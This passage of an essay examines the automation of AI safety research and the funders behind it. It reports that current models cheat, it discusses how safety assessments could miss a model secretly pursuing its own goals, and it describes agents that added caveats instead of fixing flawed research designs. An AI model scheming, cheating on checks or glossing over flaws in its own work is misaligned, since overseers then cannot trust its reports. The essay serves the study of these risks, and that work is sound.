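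The agents' methods reduced all ten faults, even on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and mostly preserved the models' general abilities. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

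Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also worked on seven of these faults, each spending up to eight hours on an idea for one of them. The agents beat the best human idea for every fault, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. A fairer test compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own approach. The two groups did about equally well, so human guidance on method added little here.

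Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while Chen and colleagues pay their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for a human researcher to spend eight hours on one idea. Neither figure includes the computing needed to train and test the models.

People still chose the faults and the benchmarks. If a failure is new or rare and has no benchmark, agents have no score to improve. Whoever builds benchmarks therefore decides much of what automated safety research covers. Failures that develop slowly are also a problem. The agents could try hundreds of methods because each took about 30 minutes to train, but a failure that appears only after an AI system has worked for days would need much longer tests.

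Opus 4.8 did much worse on questions that came without a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 in model use for each. It completed all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of its papers, rating them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets. When automated reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Both stopped with more than half of their budget unspent.

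Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same weaknesses, but companies have since released stronger models. For now, the comparison suggests that giving agents a good measure of success can matter as much as a larger budget.

### When nobody can check the answer

Many of the most important safety questions don't have such a measure. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next generation is safe. This research would lead to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be convincing but badly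 wrong, even if the agents have no hidden goals.

Their argument starts from what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and which people tend to judge wrongly. One such task is deciding what a test shows about behavior outside the test. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they rely on substitutes such as tests of honesty. Another such task is combining evidence from many studies that share the same assumptions.

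Shared assumptions can greatly weaken the combined evidence from several studies. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and ten studies then find no sign of it. Each study would catch a scheming model half the time and never gives a false alarm. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and could not have caught a scheming model, the probability falls only to about 9%, even if every study was done competently.

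Human research has this weakness too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from agents. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Agents also produce more work than people can review carefully. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but an error in safety research might come to light only after a company has released a dangerous model.

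Some evidence supports parts of this argument. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing flattery used the same basic approach, so agents can be very alike. Current models also cheat, but we know only about the cases that people caught. Nobody can directly count the errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues suggest estimating them by having non-experts judge work that experts can already check.

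Companies' incentives could make the problem worse, because a company that wants to release a model gains when an assessment finds it safe, and in the short run it gains almost as much if the assessment is wrong. Someone is therefore willing to pay for a safety assessment, but there may be no one willing to pay for research that questions its result.

Jan Leike, who left OpenAI's Superalignment team for Anthropic, made the best case for the opposite view in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay published four months before the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. He agrees that fuzzy tasks are an unsolved problem and reports little progress on them in 2025. But he thinks researchers can get around much of the problem by making more questions measurable, letting agents try many ideas, and repeating the most interesting results many times. In his view, researchers only need to build an AI researcher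 that is as good as they are and that they have reason to trust, and it could then work on aligning a superintelligence. People could still read and understand what it did because it would work at a human level.

Later successes with measurable problems support Leike's optimism about those problems. Repeating results helps less when the studies share an assumption. In the example above, a thousand more studies with the same possible flaw would leave the probability of scheming at about 9%. Only a study that doesn't depend on the assumption could lower it much further. Leike's point that people can still follow the work is stronger, but reading it can take a long time. Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to check a cryptographic result that a model had found in a week.

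Not automating safety research has risks too. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for trying extremely hard to automate it, despite the many ways this could fail. Otherwise AI might speed up work on more powerful systems while safety research still depends on a small number of people.

Bowkis and colleagues also say that choosing research directions is hard to supervise. An agent that proposes safety questions may leave out an important one, and a person reading its list could easily overlook the omission.

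### What $10 million would buy

Cheap research labor could still make many neglected questions affordable to study. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that halves the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The project took 60 hours and about $100,000 in model use. At that price, a charity or government agency could fund about 100 such projects for $10 million.

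Researchers' time adds to the cost. In a similar project on a weakened version of the encryption standard AES, the model also used about $100,000 worth of computing, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the result. If the checking took 320 hours at $150 an hour, it added $48,000, and $10 million would fund about 67 such projects instead of 100. If one in ten succeeded, which is close to the share of problems on which OpenAI's model got results in October, the money would produce about seven results. That could still be worthwhile if one of them revealed a serious weakness in a widely used cipher.

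The price will also vary with the question. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by an outside cryptographer, points out that the HAWK attack combined well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Questions that need new ideas may cost much more. Others will cost less, as the $18,000 project by Wen and colleagues shows. HAWK was in an official US competition, so people already knew it needed testing. A funder who wants to help with neglected questions must first pay someone to find them.

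Outsiders with enough money would still lack access to unreleased models and to companies' records of conversations. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) describes the model that found the attacks as unreleased, so an outsider with $100,000 could not have paid to use it.

Large experiments also take more computing than a typical grant covers, especially if a failure appears only in long runs or in the biggest models. Expert reviewers are scarce even when there is money to pay them. Anthropic says its cryptography work is reaching the limits of its researchers' knowledge, and that they have spent most of their time in recent months checking the model's results. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because a proper review takes an expert days. Cheaper agents will worsen this shortage by producing more work to review.

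### Who pays in 2026

AI companies pay for much of the research, but outsiders know more about what other funders spend. Manifund, a grantmaking platform, estimates what each of these funders will give this year in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1. Many of the figures are best guesses, and they include training and policy work as well as research. The table shows the largest funders on that list and the UK government's main program.

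| Funder | Expected amount in 2026 | How it picks topics |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $1 billion for catastrophic risks, not only from AI | Mostly its own research, with some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Four areas of its own choosing, with no way to apply for AI safety work |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Advises large donors and mostly looks for projects itself |
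| Macroscopic | $100 million | Mostly its own research, on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | Looks for neglected work, mainly in Asia and Europe, and takes no unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Part-time recommenders assess applications |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Part-time evaluators assess applications |
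| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | £27 million, awarded in February | Open call, then expert review |

Applicants to the Alignment Project propose the research questions. The project received more than 800 applications, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether the results could be used, and the team's ability. They shortlisted 101 and funded 60 after expert review. The winners include economists who study how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and physicists who want to make training results more predictable.

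Governments, charities and companies, including OpenAI, contribute to this fund. Canada's AI safety institute also supports researchers through it, according to the Canadian research institute Amii (2026). The money from these organizations largely goes through one selection process. The UK institute had promised another round for the summer, but later said on its page *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

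The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is new to this field. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* announced that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for work on biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The foundation chose these areas because they combine large near-term risks with a chance of immediate impact. That reasoning favors problems people can already see over ones that may appear in later models. By November 1, the foundation had not published a list of these grants and was still recruiting a program officer for model safety, a role its *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* describes as "founding grantmaker."

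### Depending on a few donors

Philanthropy fills some of the gaps that companies leave, but it depends on a few people. Coefficient Giving accounts for just over half of the roughly $1.85 billion that Manifund expects from the 13 funders on its list, though some of that money will go to other risks. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz provide most of Coefficient Giving's funding. Moskovitz also gave $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn gave the other $34 million. Both men are also funding Lightcone Commons. A researcher who applies to several of these funds may be asking the same donors for money each time.

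Their decisions can be hard to predict. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $2 million to $4 million through one part of its 2026 round but recommended $31 million. In October it withdrew a grant recommendation because it objected to the researcher's public statements. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals, announced in August that it was closing. Donors are entitled to make such choices, but the choices matter more when researchers have few other funders. Nonprofit drug developers faced the same difficulty when the Gates Foundation cut its grants.

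Even so, these donors have some priorities of their own. Tallinn wants work on off-switches and speed limits for AI, which would restrict the companies' products. Macroscopic funds research on AI welfare, and Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies. Coefficient gives away its stakes in AI companies so that its policy grants stay independent of their profits. The OpenAI Foundation has a more obvious conflict of interest because its wealth depends on OpenAI. Its grants on young people will be an early test of whether it supports research that could hurt the company's sales.

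Some safety questions may go unanswered for lack of founders rather than money. Coefficient Giving writes that there are "critical, unsolved AI safety problems that no one owns" and is looking for founders to start organizations to work on them. It offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million, depending on an organization's stage. Cheap research labor could let such organizations start with fewer people. But Coefficient also publishes a list of the projects it wants, so founders who want its funding have reason to choose from that list.

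### Ways to fund neglected questions

Giving outside researchers their own computing power would address one of the clearest obstacles. According to DIGIT, the Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. That is about $6.7 million, enough for 67 efforts at HAWK's price. Researchers who hold credits for an approved project don't have to compete for computers with a company's profitable uses. Nobody has measured whether these credits changed what researchers study. The best evidence is indirect. Newcomers took up new questions when engineered mice and motion sensors became easier to get.

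A pledge to reserve computing should come with published figures, which OpenAI never gave for its 20% pledge. Even a large public computing program can leave out important questions, as the Genesis Mission left out climate science. Reserving a fixed share of computing for outside proposals would protect such questions better than enlarging the general pool.

For some questions, access to data matters more than computing. AI agents cannot work out how chatbots affect lonely teenagers without evidence about real conversations, however many agents there are. Companies offer outside researchers some help, such as the six-month OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which provides stipends, access to models and technical support, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). But OpenAI names the areas it wants studied, and researchers cannot learn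 how people use a product from model access alone. A legal right to study conversation records in a secure setting would go further, though it would have to protect users' privacy. There is little evidence yet on how such a right would work for AI, so the case for it rests mostly on the lack of any substitute.

Funders can also pay to make a question easier to check. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, which agents could then work on. This may be the best use of a small budget, because one good benchmark can influence how other people use a great deal of computing. But if the benchmark misses what matters, agents will use that computing to produce impressive scores and the false confidence that Bowkis and colleagues fear.

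Prizes have a similar limitation, because if nobody can check an answer, the prize goes to whoever convinces the judges. Cheap research labor still makes prizes more attractive, since more people can afford to try without a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, which would look for security risks before models are released. Judges can tell whether an inspection took place. The much smaller Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, has paid $75,000 in prizes for completed research.

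Grants that leave the question to the recipient are the best way to reach problems that no funder has thought of. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already lets about 40 people approve fast grants from budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, which spreads the choice beyond its main donors. No one has good measurements of how this has affected the range of research. The Howard Hughes comparison in biomedicine is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of giving researchers freedom.

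AI makes it cheap to run a better test. The Alignment Project turned down about 740 applications. The project by Wen and colleagues cost $18,000, and giving each of those applicants that much to spend on AI agents would cost about $13 million. A funder with less money could choose at random among the proposals that passed a basic check, let the winners change their questions as they went, and compare their work with that of the applicants who were not chosen.
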